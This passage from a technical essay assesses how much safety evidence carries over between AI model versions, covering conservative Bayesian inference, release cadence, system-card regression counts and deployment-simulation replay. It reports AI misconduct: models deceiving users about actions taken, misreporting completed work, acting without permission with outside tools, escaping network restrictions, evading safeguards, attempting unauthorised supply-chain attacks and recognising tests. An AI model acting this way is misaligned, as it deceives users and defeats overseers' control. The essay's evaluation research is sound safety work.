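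ISO 26262, the equivalent standard for cars, also has a proven-in-use route. BSI's *Road vehicles functional safety supporting processes* lists it alongside change management. In a worked example, ISO (2012) analyzes changes before setting target values for the record. A carmaker therefore has to examine what changed before relying on past use.

Aviation authorities are more sceptical. DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software, warns engineers not to infer a failure rate from the standard to which a team developed its software. Daniels and Tudor report that industry is pressing regulators to accept off-the-shelf and open-source software because of its product service history, aviation's term for a record of past use. They object that any change to the software should restart that record unless the developer can show that the earlier data still apply.

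Fixing faults doesn't produce a clean record either. Daniels and Tudor compare a program that runs for 10,000 hours without a failure with one that fails ten times in 10,000 hours and has all ten faults repaired. Neither program has a known fault at the end, but Daniels and Tudor would expect the second to fail again in new ways. A developer that repairs an AI model's failures every few weeks has a record like the second program's.

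Daniels and Tudor also doubt that a long clean record means much. A program that mishandles 29 February could run without failure from 1 March 2016 to 28 February 2020, or 35,040 hours, and fail the next day. They prefer mathematical proof that a program meets its specification. Such a proof is impractical for a large language model, because nobody has written a complete specification of how one should behave.

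Other rules compare the new system with the old one directly. *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) gives two examples. French law requires a changed railway system to be at least as safe overall as it was before. Under the simplified US 510(k) procedure, the maker of a new medical device has to show that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market.

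These tests allow changes, but they don't specify how sure an assessor must be that the new system is as good as the old one, or how much of the old record then applies. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao say in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) that assessors often reuse all of the old evidence or none of it.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

An assessor can give the old version's record partial weight by combining it with a judgement about the change between versions. Ordinary Bayesian methods require a complete prior, which gives a probability to every possible failure rate. Few assessors can justify so much detail, and if they choose a prior because it makes the mathematics easy, they may build in optimism they have no evidence for.

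Conservative Bayesian inference avoids this problem in four steps:

1. Choose the claim to assess, such as "this version fails no more than once in 100,000 interactions".
2. State only the beliefs that the evidence can support.
3. Consider every prior that is compatible with those beliefs.
4. Update each prior with the operating record, and report the result that is least favourable to the claim.

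Suppose an assessor is 70% confident that a version fails at most once in a million interactions, has no other beliefs about its failure rate, and wants to assess the claim that it fails at most once in 100,000. The worst prior puts the 70% at exactly one in a million and the other 30% just above one in 100,000, because failure-free use is then the weakest evidence that the version meets the claim. Under this prior, it takes about 416,000 failure-free interactions to reach 99% confidence in the claim.

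Zhao and colleagues used the same method to calculate the figure of 69 million miles for self-driving cars. They warn that no single prior is the worst for every question, so an assessor who finds the worst prior for one claim and reuses it for another may get an optimistic answer.

Similar caution is needed when the record itself is uncertain. If two failures occurred and nobody knows which of two types each one was, Salako and Muhammad calculate the confidence for every possible combination of types and use the lowest.

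### Replacing a system with a better one

Littlewood and colleagues extended the method to pairs of systems. Their typical case is a nuclear plant replacing its emergency shutdown system with a new one that does the same job. The assessor knows a good deal about the old system and much less about the new one, but has some confidence that the new one is no worse. This is the confidence in improvement, φ (phi).

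Suppose that the old system is known to fail once in 1,000 demands and that φ is 90%. The remaining 10% is the chance that the new system is worse, and the assessor has not said how much worse. The worst prior therefore has it failing every time, and the expected failure probability is

0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 1 ≈ 0.10.

A few tests are enough to rule out such an extreme. In a slightly more cautious example, the assessor is 99% sure that the old system fails no more than once in 1,000 demands. After ten tests of the new system without a failure, the worst-case expected failure probability is about 0.005, and after 1,000 it falls to 0.00104.

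More testing then achieves almost nothing, because the figure can't fall below 0.001. A new system that is no worse than the old one may be only as good, and the old one may be no better than its bound. To get a lower figure, the assessor has to say how likely it is that the old system is much better than one in 1,000. If the assessor also thinks there is a 50% chance that the old system has no faults, 10,000 clean tests of the new one bring the figure down to 0.000037.

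### Why the old system's distribution is a poor prior

Littlewood and colleagues found that using everything known about the old system's failure rate as the prior for the new one can make the new system look better than it is. This can happen even when the new system is certainly no worse than the old one, which would make the prior seem cautious.

In one of Littlewood and colleagues' examples, the old system's failure probability averages about one in 1,000 but could be much lower or several times higher. The assessor is 100% certain that the new system is no worse. The table compares the researchers' worst case with an ordinary Bayesian calculation that uses the old system's distribution as the prior.

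| Clean tests of the new system | Expected failure rate, old distribution as prior | Expected failure rate, worst case |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 2,100 | 1 in 2,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 12,000 | 1 in 7,200 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 112,000 | 1 in 38,000 |

After 100,000 clean tests, the apparently cautious method gives a failure rate only a third of the worst case.

This happens because an improvement can turn bad systems into mediocre ones, whose faults are harder to find. Suppose the old system might have failed once in 100 demands, and the new design guarantees that it would now fail only once in 20,000. A thousand tests without a failure would almost rule out a rate of one in 100, but they are hardly any evidence against one in 20,000. An assessor who uses the old distribution will wrongly count these tests as evidence that the new system is reliable, because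 they rule out high failure rates that the improvement had already removed.

An AI developer could make the same mistake. Post-training might suppress a dangerous answer in most situations, but a few unusual prompts could still produce it. The new version would then be safer than the old one, but the developer could learn less about it from a short clean record.

The results are weaker still when confidence in the improvement is less than complete. If φ is 90% in the same example, 100,000 clean tests support an expected rate of only one in 8,800, and no amount of testing can lower it past about one in 11,700.

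### When good news about the old system lowers confidence

The examples so far concern the expected failure rate. Regulators more often want to know how confident they can be that the rate is below a limit. Salako and colleagues studied this question in 2021 for the case where both the old and new systems have clean records.

In their main example, the required limit is one failure in 100 million uses. The assessor is 90% confident that each system meets a stricter goal of one in 10 billion, and φ is 95%. The table applies their formula to a new system before its first use.

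| Clean uses of the old system | Worst-case confidence that the new system meets the limit |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 100 million | 92% |
| 460 million | 94% |
| 10 billion | 86% |
| 45 billion | 16% |
| 100 billion | under 0.1% |

At first, failure-free use of the old system makes it less likely that both systems are mediocre, so confidence in the new one rises. That confidence peaks at about 460 million uses and then falls sharply.

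The collapse comes from the 5% chance that the new system is worse. The assessor has not said in which cases it would be worse, so the worst prior assigns the whole 5% to the case where the old system is almost perfect and the new one just misses the limit. As the old system's clean record grows, that case becomes the most likely explanation for the record.

The assessor's stated beliefs don't rule out the idea that an excellent old system implies an inadequate new one, though Salako and colleagues expect readers to reject it. They recommend that an assessor who gets such a result look for relevant evidence left out of the analysis, or for an error in how the evidence was translated into mathematics. They also warn that an absurd prior may be the extreme form of a reasonable one, in which case the assessor can't simply discard it.

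Engineers can reasonably hold this belief if they know that systems built by a newer process are no worse than those built by an older one in 95% of random comparisons. But if one of the older systems turns out to be exceptionally good, its replacement has less than a 95% chance of matching it. AI developers may face the same problem. If a version happened to come out of training unusually resistant to a certain kind of misuse, another training run would probably give a more typical result. A developer's success rate over many past releases would then overstate φ for the replacement of its best version.

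### Unconditional improvement and its ceiling

In *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation*, Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini (2022) avoid the collapse with a stronger assumption, which they call unconditional improvement. They assume that the new system has the same probability φ of being no worse than the old one, whatever the old system's true failure rate. An excellent record for the old system then can't be evidence that the new one is worse.

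The assumption suits changes that can only remove failures, such as adding an independent monitor that can stop dangerous actions. If the monitor works as intended, the new system fails only where the old one would also have failed. The remaining doubt is whether there are mistakes in the design or analysis. For dangerous actions, the monitor that OpenAI added to GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 is roughly this kind of change. The assumption doesn't suit retraining, which can create failures in situations that the old version handled well.

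If unconditional improvement holds and the old version has had unlimited use without a failure, the worst-case confidence that the new version meets the required limit is

φ(1 − ε)^n / [φ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − φ)(1 − p)^n].

Here n is the number of failure-free interactions with the new version, p is the required limit on its failure rate, and ε (epsilon) is a stricter goal that the assessor had some confidence both versions would meet. Under the worst prior, the new version fails at rate ε with probability φ, and otherwise at a rate just above p.

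On release day, n is 0, both powers equal 1, and the formula gives φ. The old version's record can't raise confidence above φ, even if it includes trillions of interactions, because it contains no evidence about whether the change did harm. If φ is 90%, a regulator who requires 90% confidence could in theory accept the new version without testing it in operation, but one who requires 99% has to wait for evidence from the new version.

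The amount of evidence follows from the odds, as it did for self-driving cars. When p and ε are small, the odds that the new version meets the limit are about

φ / (1 − φ) × e^(n(p − ε)).

If φ is 90%, the odds start at 9 to 1 and have to reach 99 to 1 for 99% confidence, which is a factor of 11. The natural logarithm of 11 is about 2.4, which gives

n ≈ 2.4 / (p − ε).

With a limit of one in 100,000 and a goal of one in a million, n is about 270,000 interactions. The assessor who was 70% confident in a version with no predecessor needed 416,000 for the same claim. An unlimited clean record for the old version therefore reduces the number of interactions needed with the new one by about 150,000. The old record's effect on confidence is greatest just after release and fades as the new version builds up its own record.

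A version that meets the limit may still not produce a clean record. If its true failure rate is one in 200,000, half the permitted rate, it has about a 26% chance of handling 270,000 interactions without a failure. The formula doesn't apply after a failure, so the assessor would need a different calculation.

### When release cadence becomes the limit

A popular version gets 270,000 interactions almost immediately, so frequent replacement barely weakens claims about common failures. For rarer failures, the wait for enough interactions grows in proportion to their rarity. The table shows this wait at the working figure of 500 million interactions a day and at 2.5 billion, roughly all of ChatGPT's traffic. It keeps φ at 90%, the target at 99% and the stricter goal at a tenth of the limit.

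| Limit on the failure rate | Clean interactions needed | Time at 500 million a day | Time at 2.5 billion a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 270,000 | 46 seconds | 9 seconds |
| 1 in 100 million | 270 million | 13 hours | 3 hours |
| 1 in 1 billion | 2.7 billion | 5 days | 1 day |
| 1 in 10 billion | 27 billion | 53 days | 11 days |
| 1 in 100 billion | 270 billion | 533 days | 107 days |

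Even if a version handled all of ChatGPT's traffic, it would take 107 days before anyone could be 99% confident that it met a limit of one in 100 billion. That is longer than the 90 days in which a version gets most of its use, and longer than any recent gap between OpenAI's flagships, so the developer would probably replace the version before then.

Release cadence limits what a clean record can show if a version is replaced before its record is long enough. The strictest limit that 90 days of clean use can support depends on how much relevant use the version gets in that time.

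| Relevant use of the version | Clean interactions in 90 days | Strictest limit supported |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 billion a day | 225 billion | 1 in 84 billion |
| 500 million a day | 45 billion | 1 in 17 billion |
| 5 million a day | 450 million | 1 in 170 million |
| 50 high-stakes interactions a day | 4,500 | 1 in 1,700 |

When a version is in service for less time, its record can rule out only more common failures. At 500 million interactions a day, a version that is ChatGPT's default for 27 days can support a limit on the failure rate no lower than one in 5 billion. For a version that lasts a week as the newest model in its line, as GPT-6 Sol did, the limit is one in 1.3 billion.

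Correlation between interactions has a larger effect. In the earlier example of requests that each occur 45 times, 45 billion interactions were equivalent to only 1.4 billion independent ones. That would raise the threshold from one in 17 billion to about one in 530 million.

The last row of the table matters most for safety. It covers the high-stakes interactions described earlier, which make up about 50 of the version's 500 million interactions a day. Even with an unlimited clean record from the old version, 90 days would be too short to confirm with 99% confidence that the failure rate in these interactions is no more than one in 10,000.

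More confidence in improvement has only a modest effect unless φ is close to the target. For a version with 45 billion clean interactions, raising φ from 50% to 95% changes the strictest supported limit from one in 9 billion to one in 25 billion, less than a factor of three. At 99%, the version would need no clean use of its own, but an assessor would have to justify 99% confidence that retraining had not made a rare failure more likely. Littlewood and colleagues knew of no real case in which anyone had put a number on such a belief. Suitable evidence could include how often past fixes had made a system worse, which AI developers can measure much more easily for common failures than for rare ones.

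The old version's record may also be too short to reach the ceiling. For a limit of one in 100,000, 45 billion clean interactions are practically unlimited. For one in 100 billion they are not. Suppose an assessor starts out 70% confident that the old version fails no more than once in a trillion interactions, and the worst prior puts the other 30% just above one in 100 billion. A clean record of 45 billion interactions raises the 70% to only 78%. If φ is 90%, the old record guarantees confidence in the new version of only about

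0.9 × 78% ≈ 70%.

If the old version had instead handled all of ChatGPT's traffic for 90 days, the result would be about 85%. So for the rarest failures, a short service life weakens the evidence about both versions, because too little experience carries over from the old version and the new one is not in use long enough to make up for it.

### A thousand old trials for 120 new ones

In August 2026, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues published an example that states how much new evidence a given amount of old evidence can replace. A self-driving car has operated in a city during autumn and winter and will now operate there in spring and summer. It must fail in no more than one in 1,000 driving scenarios. The assessor is 80% confident that the car meets a stricter goal of one failure in 10,000 in each season, and 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous than winter.

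After 200 clean scenarios in summer, an assessor who ignores the winter record can be about 84% confident that the car meets the limit. Counting the 1,000 clean winter scenarios as well raises that to about 90%. The winter scenarios replace about 120 summer ones, so each is worth roughly an eighth of a summer scenario.

The benefit of the winter scenarios levels off as their number grows, so the next 1,000 would replace fewer than 120. The result also depends on the assessor's initial beliefs. The example uses the ordinary form of φ, for which the 2021 model eventually produced falling confidence, although the example stops at 1,000 old scenarios.

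In this example, the driving conditions changed but the car's software did not. The assessor could support the 90% confidence with measurements, since adverse scenarios made up 14% of winter driving and 9% of summer driving. When an AI developer replaces a version, users may ask much the same questions the next day, but different weights produce the answers, and the developer has no equivalent of the weather data to show whether those weights are safer. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave changes to the system itself for future work. If the developer were less than 90% confident of improvement, its exchange rate would probably be worse than eight to one.

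### Several changes in a row

The methods above cover one change, but AI developers make many. Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini describe their 2022 result as a step towards combining experience across several changes. They point out that some changes are made to improve performance and give no reason to expect better safety. New AI versions are often changes of this kind.

A simple calculation shows how quickly the link to an old record can weaken. OpenAI's line of flagships went through seven changes between GPT-5 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Suppose that each change had an independent 90% chance of leaving a certain failure no more likely than before. The chance that all seven did so is

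0.9⁷ ≈ 48%.

The chance that the last version is no worse than the first is somewhat higher, because a later improvement can make up for an earlier setback. The loss of confidence hardly matters for common failures, since each version's own use restores it within hours. But no version in the series would be in use long enough to restore confidence about a failure that occurs once in 100 billion interactions.

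Earlier versions can also provide evidence about the process that produced them. In *Conservative claims for the probability of perfection of a software-based system*, Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2018) consider a system whose developers had already built several similar ones by the same process, all of which ran without failure during extensive use. Those records suggest that the process can produce software with no faults of the relevant kind. This argument is weaker for AI because developers seldom use exactly the same training process for successive versions.

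## What carries over from one AI model version to the next?

The calculations above use an assumed value for φ, the confidence that a new version is no worse than the old one. To justify a value, an assessor can look at which parts of the old system the developer kept and how often earlier updates made a failure more common.

### What developers keep

A post-training update usually keeps the base model. A new base model replaces all the weights that produced the old operating record, but the developer can reuse much of its other work.

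| What can carry over | Survives a post-training update? | Survives a new base model? |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Yes, though further training adjusts its weights | No |
| Training data | Yes | Mostly, with newer data added |
| Post-training recipe | Partly, since the update is often a change to the recipe | Partly, and the same recipe may have different effects |
| Tests built from past failures | Yes | Yes, but the new model may pass them all |
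| Filters outside the model | Yes | Yes, usually after retuning |
| Staff knowledge | Yes | Yes, though old faults may have new causes |

Tests are the most direct way to preserve what a developer has learned from failures. OpenAI builds some of its safety tests from difficult conversations with real users. It introduced these tests because its models had begun to pass nearly all of the earlier ones, according to the system card for GPT-5.6, the safety report that accompanies the model. A test that every version passes can still catch the return of an old fault, but it can't show which of two versions is safer. Tests also lose value if their questions end up in the training data, so Anthropic recommends new and varied ones, according to Business Standard. OpenAI also tests its monitoring software against recordings of past incidents.

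Filters and monitors can outlast a model, but how well they work depends on the model they are used with. Anthropic adjusted the filters around Claude Fable 5.1 so that they wrongly blocked fewer requests than Fable 5's had at launch. It still chose a wider safety margin than it might have, because the new model was more capable at cyberattacks. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning that its written reasoning is a poorer guide to what it is doing. A monitor that relies on this reasoning could therefore work less well on Astra than it did on Sol.

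Some corrections are never trained into a model's weights. Claude Fable 5 handled some conversations about suicide and self-harm worse than earlier models had. Anthropic fixed most of the problem by changing the system prompt on claude.ai, its own chat site, and left the training fix for later releases. A developer can copy a system prompt change to the next version in minutes, but the change doesn't protect people who use the model through another company's software.

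### How much behaviour persists

The best public evidence comes from *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, in which Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. The conversations involved four successive versions that reason before they answer: GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. An automated grader checked for 20 kinds of failure. The table shows some of the failure rates in real use, per 100,000 replies.

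| Failure | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 322.3 |
| Misrepresenting whether work is complete | 256.0 | 259.1 |
| Lying about the use of tools | 65.0 | 206.8 |
| Claiming real-world experiences | 49.0 | 34.5 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 39.0 |
| Self-harm content | 5.1 | 3.7 |

Failures that were common in GPT-5.2 were mostly still common in GPT-5.4. Across all 20 categories, the correlation between the logarithms of the two versions' failure rates is about 0.87. A forecast that each rate would stay the same would have been off by a factor of about 1.5 in the median category and five or six in the worst.

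GPT-5.1 sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched the web, a fault Williams and colleagues call calculator hacking. The fault persisted in later versions, falling to 11 per 100,000 replies in GPT-5.2 and then rising to 35 in GPT-5.4.

Rates also changed while a version was in service. In the median category, they varied more within one version's deployment than between adjacent versions, but the categories with the largest changes varied more between versions. OpenAI was updating its system prompts during this time, so the weights may not explain all of the differences between versions.

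Experiments suggest that traits pass more readily between models that share a base model. In 2025, Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues trained a model to favour owls and had it write lists of numbers that never mentioned owls. A second model trained on these lists also came to favour owls, but generally only if both had the same base model. Weaknesses can spread more widely. In 2023, Andy Zou and colleagues found that text designed to get around the safeguards of small open-weight models often worked on commercial models too.

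When faults persist from one version to the next, experience with older versions is more relevant to newer ones. Suppose a base model has a fault that appears once in 100 billion interactions, and four versions built on it inherit the fault at the same rate. If each version has 45 billion interactions, the chance of seeing the fault at least once rises from 36% with one version to 83% with all four.

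But when traits persist across versions, the versions are less independent. Calculator hacking appeared in three consecutive versions, and the later two may have inherited it from the first, so the three cases are weak evidence about how often AI training in general produces such a fault.

### Two updates that went wrong

An update can also introduce a fault into a model with a long record of use. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, which had been in ChatGPT for almost a year. Users soon complained that the model flattered them and praised bad ideas, and OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April.

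OpenAI later blamed several changes that had each looked helpful but may have combined badly. One was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The model had done well in standard tests and in a trial with a small group of users. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and went ahead.

OpenAI caught the problems with GPT-6.1 Astra before release. It had planned to launch the model in ChatGPT and its coding agent Codex in October 2026, but announced on 28 September, 25 days after GPT-6 Astra came out, that it had shelved the release. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that the new model was worse than GPT-6 Astra in two areas, according to a passage quoted by the AI blogger thezvi.

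The first was deception. GPT-6.1 Astra was less honest with users about which actions it had taken. The second was what OpenAI calls scope authorisation. The model would continue with a task without asking for permission and sometimes used outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe.

Earlier models sometimes stopped before finishing a difficult task, and GPT-6.1 Astra improved on them by doing this less often, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests*. But a model that persists through obstacles may also continue when it should stop and ask. "For anything regarding safety and alignment, there's a trade-off," Jain said, as quoted by Rai (2026) in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*.

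OpenAI said it would look for the root cause of GPT-6.1 Astra's deceptive behaviour and use the same base model for later GPT-6 versions, with training that rewards the correct behaviour, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*. It released GPT-6.2 Astra 50 days after shelving GPT-6.1. A different post-training run could avoid the faults if they arose in post-training, but if they came from the base model, later training might only make them rarer and harder to find.

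Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* points out that the shelved version was a different model from the one whose escape from network restrictions had led OpenAI to pause training earlier that month. OpenAI found the regressions by testing the new version, because no amount of use of GPT-6 Astra could have revealed them.

GPT-6 Astra did better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on some measures and worse on others. OpenAI reports that Astra responded more safely to difficult requests. When OpenAI reran more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra produced about half as many serious warnings of misalignment as Sol, according to Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra*. Astra never tried to get around a safeguard that Sol had tried to evade in 5% of cases.

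The UK government's AI Security Institute found the opposite trend when it tested whether models would carry out an unauthorised supply-chain attack (tampering with software that other people's systems depend on). Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that Astra did so in 29.2% of simulated runs, Sol in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 in none of a smaller set. The institute ran the tests without OpenAI's usual safeguards and noted that the models may have behaved differently if they suspected a simulation. Because the results are this mixed, an assessor needs a separate φ for each kind of failure.

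### Right answers that become wrong

An overall score can hide a regression. Suppose an update turns a share W of a model's answers from wrong to right and a share R from right to wrong. Its accuracy then changes by

W − R.

If accuracy rises from 90% to 92%, the new version could have corrected the old version's errors on 2% of questions and made no new ones, or corrected 7% and made new errors on 5%. Machine-learning researchers call it a negative flip when the new version gets a question wrong that the old version got right. For these questions, the old version's good record gives false reassurance about the new one.

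Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. The March version identified whether numbers were prime with 84% accuracy, and the June version with 51%. At least 33% of the answers must therefore have changed from right to wrong, and more if any changed from wrong to right.

Developers can reduce negative flips through training. In 2024, Jessica Echterhoff and colleagues, mostly at Apple, added a training step to keep a new model compatible with the old one. This step reduced negative flips by up to 40% in the update from Meta's Llama 1 to Llama 2.

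An update may also appear better when it isn't. Developers often test several candidates and choose the one with the best score. Because the scores are noisy, the best one is usually partly due to luck and exaggerates the real gain.

*BRIDGE* (Sunaryono, 2026) measured this effect in small models that classify rows of data, such as patient records. The experiments used 76 real datasets and clinical tasks, plus 1,400 synthetic ones. In each trial, a program chose the best of many possible changes to a working model (173 in the standard case). Sunaryono then compared the updated model with the original on data not used in the choice.

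The simplest rule accepts any update with a better score. Depending on the collection of tasks, 12.5% to 25.6% of the updates it accepted were false improvements, meaning they were no better than the original model on new data. Small gains were the least reliable. When the apparent gain was half a percentage point or less, 38% to 64% of accepted updates were false improvements, compared with at most 4% when it was above two points.

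BRIDGE is a stricter rule. It divides the test data into three parts, chooses an update using two of them, tests it on the third, and repeats this until each part has been used for testing. It then resamples the combined results 20,000 times to estimate how much the gain could vary by chance. It accepts the update only if the gain is more than half a percentage point in at least 95% of the resamples.

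With BRIDGE, false improvements fell to at most 1.7% of accepted updates, but BRIDGE kept only 34% to 80% of the worthwhile updates that the simplest rule accepted. A simple alternative, setting aside part of the test data to judge the chosen update, blocked false improvements almost as well but accepted fewer updates.

Sunaryono did not test language models, so the percentages may not apply to them. But language model developers face the same problem whenever they use the same tests both to choose among training runs and to prove that the chosen one is better. BRIDGE would not solve the problem of negative flips either, because it judges an update by one overall score.

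### Counting regressions in system cards

Past updates give a rough estimate of φ. Williams and colleagues cover three updates and nine kinds of disallowed content, such as harassment and violence. They report the results of OpenAI's system-card tests, which use difficult prompts, and the rates in real use.

| Update | Measures that worsened in tests | Measures that worsened in real use |
|---|---|---|
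| GPT-5 to GPT-5.1 | 8 of 9 | 5 of 9 |
| GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2 | 0 of 9 | 3 of 9 |
| GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 | 6 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
| All three | 14 of 27 | 14 of 27 |

In both tests and real use, the new version was no worse in 13 of 27 comparisons, which suggests a φ of about 48%. The matching totals are partly a coincidence, because tests and real use agreed on the direction of change in only 16 cases. Many of the changes were also small, and in real use only eight of the 27 made a failure at least 1.5 times as common. If smaller increases don't count as worse, φ rises to about 70%.

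The 27 comparisons are not independent either. In the tests, nearly every measure worsened in the first update and none did in the second. Measures in the same update have a correlation of about 0.6, so by Kish's formula the test results provide only as much information as four or five independent comparisons.

Anthropic's system cards are harder to compare because fewer of the same measures appear from one card to the next. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4 responded harmlessly to 97.27% of requests that broke the company's rules, Opus 4.1 to 98.76%, and Opus 4.5 to 99.78%. But Opus 4.5 also refused 0.23% of harmless requests, up from 0.13% for Opus 4.1.

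The comparison between Claude Sonnet 5 and Sonnet 4.6 covers more measures. Anthropic describes improvements in six areas, including hallucination, flattery and resistance to misuse. Sonnet 5 did worse in at least three others. It was easier to mislead with harmful system prompts, easier to mislead with text inserted at the start of its own reply, and more likely to refuse legitimate cybersecurity requests. About a third of these measures therefore worsened, which gives a φ of around two thirds. Results in later cards are also mixed. Anthropic found Opus 5 similar to Opus 4.8 in long conversations and better on election questions, but the election tests were new.

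These counts are biased, partly because developers choose what to test. OpenAI draws its difficult prompts from conversations in which earlier models failed. A new version may do better on those prompts while failing on others that nobody has collected.

The tests also change. OpenAI warns that its comparison figures come from recent snapshots of older models and may differ from those in earlier cards. When it updated GPT-5.6 in ChatGPT in August 2026, OpenAI added tests for users under 18. Earlier cards had no results for these tests. The blogger thezvi complains in *GPT-5.6* that many measurements can't be compared with past cards because the methods have changed.

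The counts exclude versions that developers never released, such as GPT-6.1 Astra, which would have added at least two regressions. Because the counts cover only versions that passed their developer's checks, they probably overstate how often a training run makes a model safer.

For common failures, the evidence supports a φ of perhaps 50% to 70%, well below the 90% in the earlier examples. The old version's record would therefore support much less confidence on release day. Developers may do better with the most dangerous failures because they work harder to prevent them, but such failures are too rare for these counts to show it.

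### Replaying old conversations through a new version

Developers can also measure a new version's behaviour directly before its release. OpenAI has begun to replay recent conversations through the candidate, a method it calls deployment simulation. It works as follows:

1. Take a random sample of conversations with the current version, remove identifying information and cut each one off after a message from the user.
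2. Have the candidate write the next reply.
3. Search the new replies for known failures and for kinds of failure that nobody has seen before.
4. Use the failure rates as a forecast for the candidate's first weeks in service.
5. After release, measure the real rates in the same way and compare them with the forecast.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that forecasts had a median error of a factor of 1.5. For example, if the real rate were 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast might be 15 in 100,000. When the rate of a type of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5, replay predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases, while the difficult prompts used in system cards did so in seven.

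Replay was less impressive against a simpler forecast, that each failure would stay as common as it was in the previous version. For GPT-5.4, replay did better in 11 of 20 categories, but it was no better on average. It helped most in the 11 categories that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, where it came closer in eight. (The researchers revised these forecasts after GPT-5.4's release, but before they looked at the results.)

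The largest error was for calculator hacking. Replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times the prediction. To find out why, Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations through GPT-5.4. The forecasts were still wrong, so most of the largest errors came from differences between the replay software and the real product. Without those differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

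What people ask a chatbot seems to change fairly slowly. The researchers replayed 100,000 public conversations that users had with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44, but 64% of the time the old conversations still correctly predicted which of two GPT-5 versions would do better. Outside researchers can use public conversations like these to check a model without access to OpenAI's private records.

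Replay can also reveal new faults. After GPT-5.1's release, researchers established that an automated search of replayed conversations would have found calculator hacking before the release. Replays are also harder for models to identify as tests. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of replayed conversations as tests, close to the 5.4% for real conversations, compared with at least 98.9% of conventional tests.

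The method can't reliably detect rare failures. OpenAI doesn't expect its experiments to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. If a failure occurs once in ten million conversations, a replay of one million has about a 10% chance of including it. Replaying all 45 billion of a version's interactions would take roughly as much computing power as answering them the first time.

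Replay also misses uses that only the new version makes possible. If the current version can't work unsupervised for several hours, few users will ask it to, so the replay will contain almost no such jobs, however many old conversations the developer includes.

Agents are a further difficulty because the candidate may take different actions from the old version. A recorded session shows what happened when the old version opened a file, but not what would have happened if it had deleted the file. Letting an untested model act on real systems could cause the harm the test is meant to prevent.

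OpenAI's solution is to have another model imitate the tools. It tried this on about 120,000 coding sessions by its own employees, giving the imitating model the original session and a copy of the code. A checker that had to choose between a real and an imitated session picked the imitation 49.5% of the time, so it could hardly tell them apart. In these tests, GPT-5.5 was more misaligned than GPT-5.4 in most categories.

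The original session is less helpful when the new version takes a very different path. This seriously limits its use for faults like GPT-6.1 Astra's, in which the model went beyond its assigned task and turned to outside services. Williams and colleagues caution that their results come from fairly similar versions and don't show that replay would still work after a sudden change in a model's abilities.

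## Does releasing software more often make it less reliable?

A developer that releases software more often has less time to find the faults in each version, but each version may change less. Makers of conventional software have faced this trade-off for decades, and their records show whether releasing more often led to more failures.

### Firefox's move to six-weekly releases

Until March 2011, Mozilla released a major version of its web browser, Firefox, about once a year. It then switched to one every six weeks, partly to compete with Google's Chrome. The switch let researchers compare two release schedules for the same program from the same organisation.

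Khomh, Adams and colleagues (2014), in *Understanding the impact of rapid releases on software quality*, studied Firefox crash reports from January 2010 to December 2011, covering 7 major and 29 minor versions. When Firefox crashes, it sends Mozilla a report that includes the version and how long the browser had been running. The researchers also collected the bug reports that Mozilla's testers filed for the most common crashes. A version that stays current longer attracts more bug reports, so they divided each version's bugs by the number of days until the next release.

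They found no significant difference in crashes per day or in bugs per day. Other measures did change.

| Measure | Yearly releases | Six-weekly releases |
|---|---|---|
| Median running time before a crash | 660 seconds | 360 seconds |
| Median time to fix a bug found after release | 16 days | 6 days |
| Share of those bugs fixed | At least half in almost every version | Under half in every version |
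| Average number of active developers per month | 145 | 227 |

The running-time figure covers only sessions that ended in a crash, so the drop does not necessarily mean that Firefox became less reliable. If developers fixed memory problems that crashed the browser after hours of use, the remaining crashes would happen earlier on average, even if there were fewer of them. Mozilla was working on memory use and crashes at about that time. One of its engineers told the researchers that the drop probably came from other changes around Firefox 4, the last version on the old schedule.

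The faster repairs are also less impressive than they look, because the median includes only bugs that developers fixed. Another engineer said that the harder bugs moved to later releases on the new schedule.

Crashes per day depend on how many people use a version, which the study did not adjust for. *Rapid releases and crashes*, a blog post by someone who worked on Firefox, gives crashes per 100 daily users. Under the old release schedule, the rate was 1.8 for version 3.6.20 and 1.6 for 4.0.1; under the new one, it was 1.4 for 5.0.1 and 1.6 for 6.0. In a comment on the post, Robert Kaiser warned that these rates were shaky because they also reflect factors such as how widely malware has spread.

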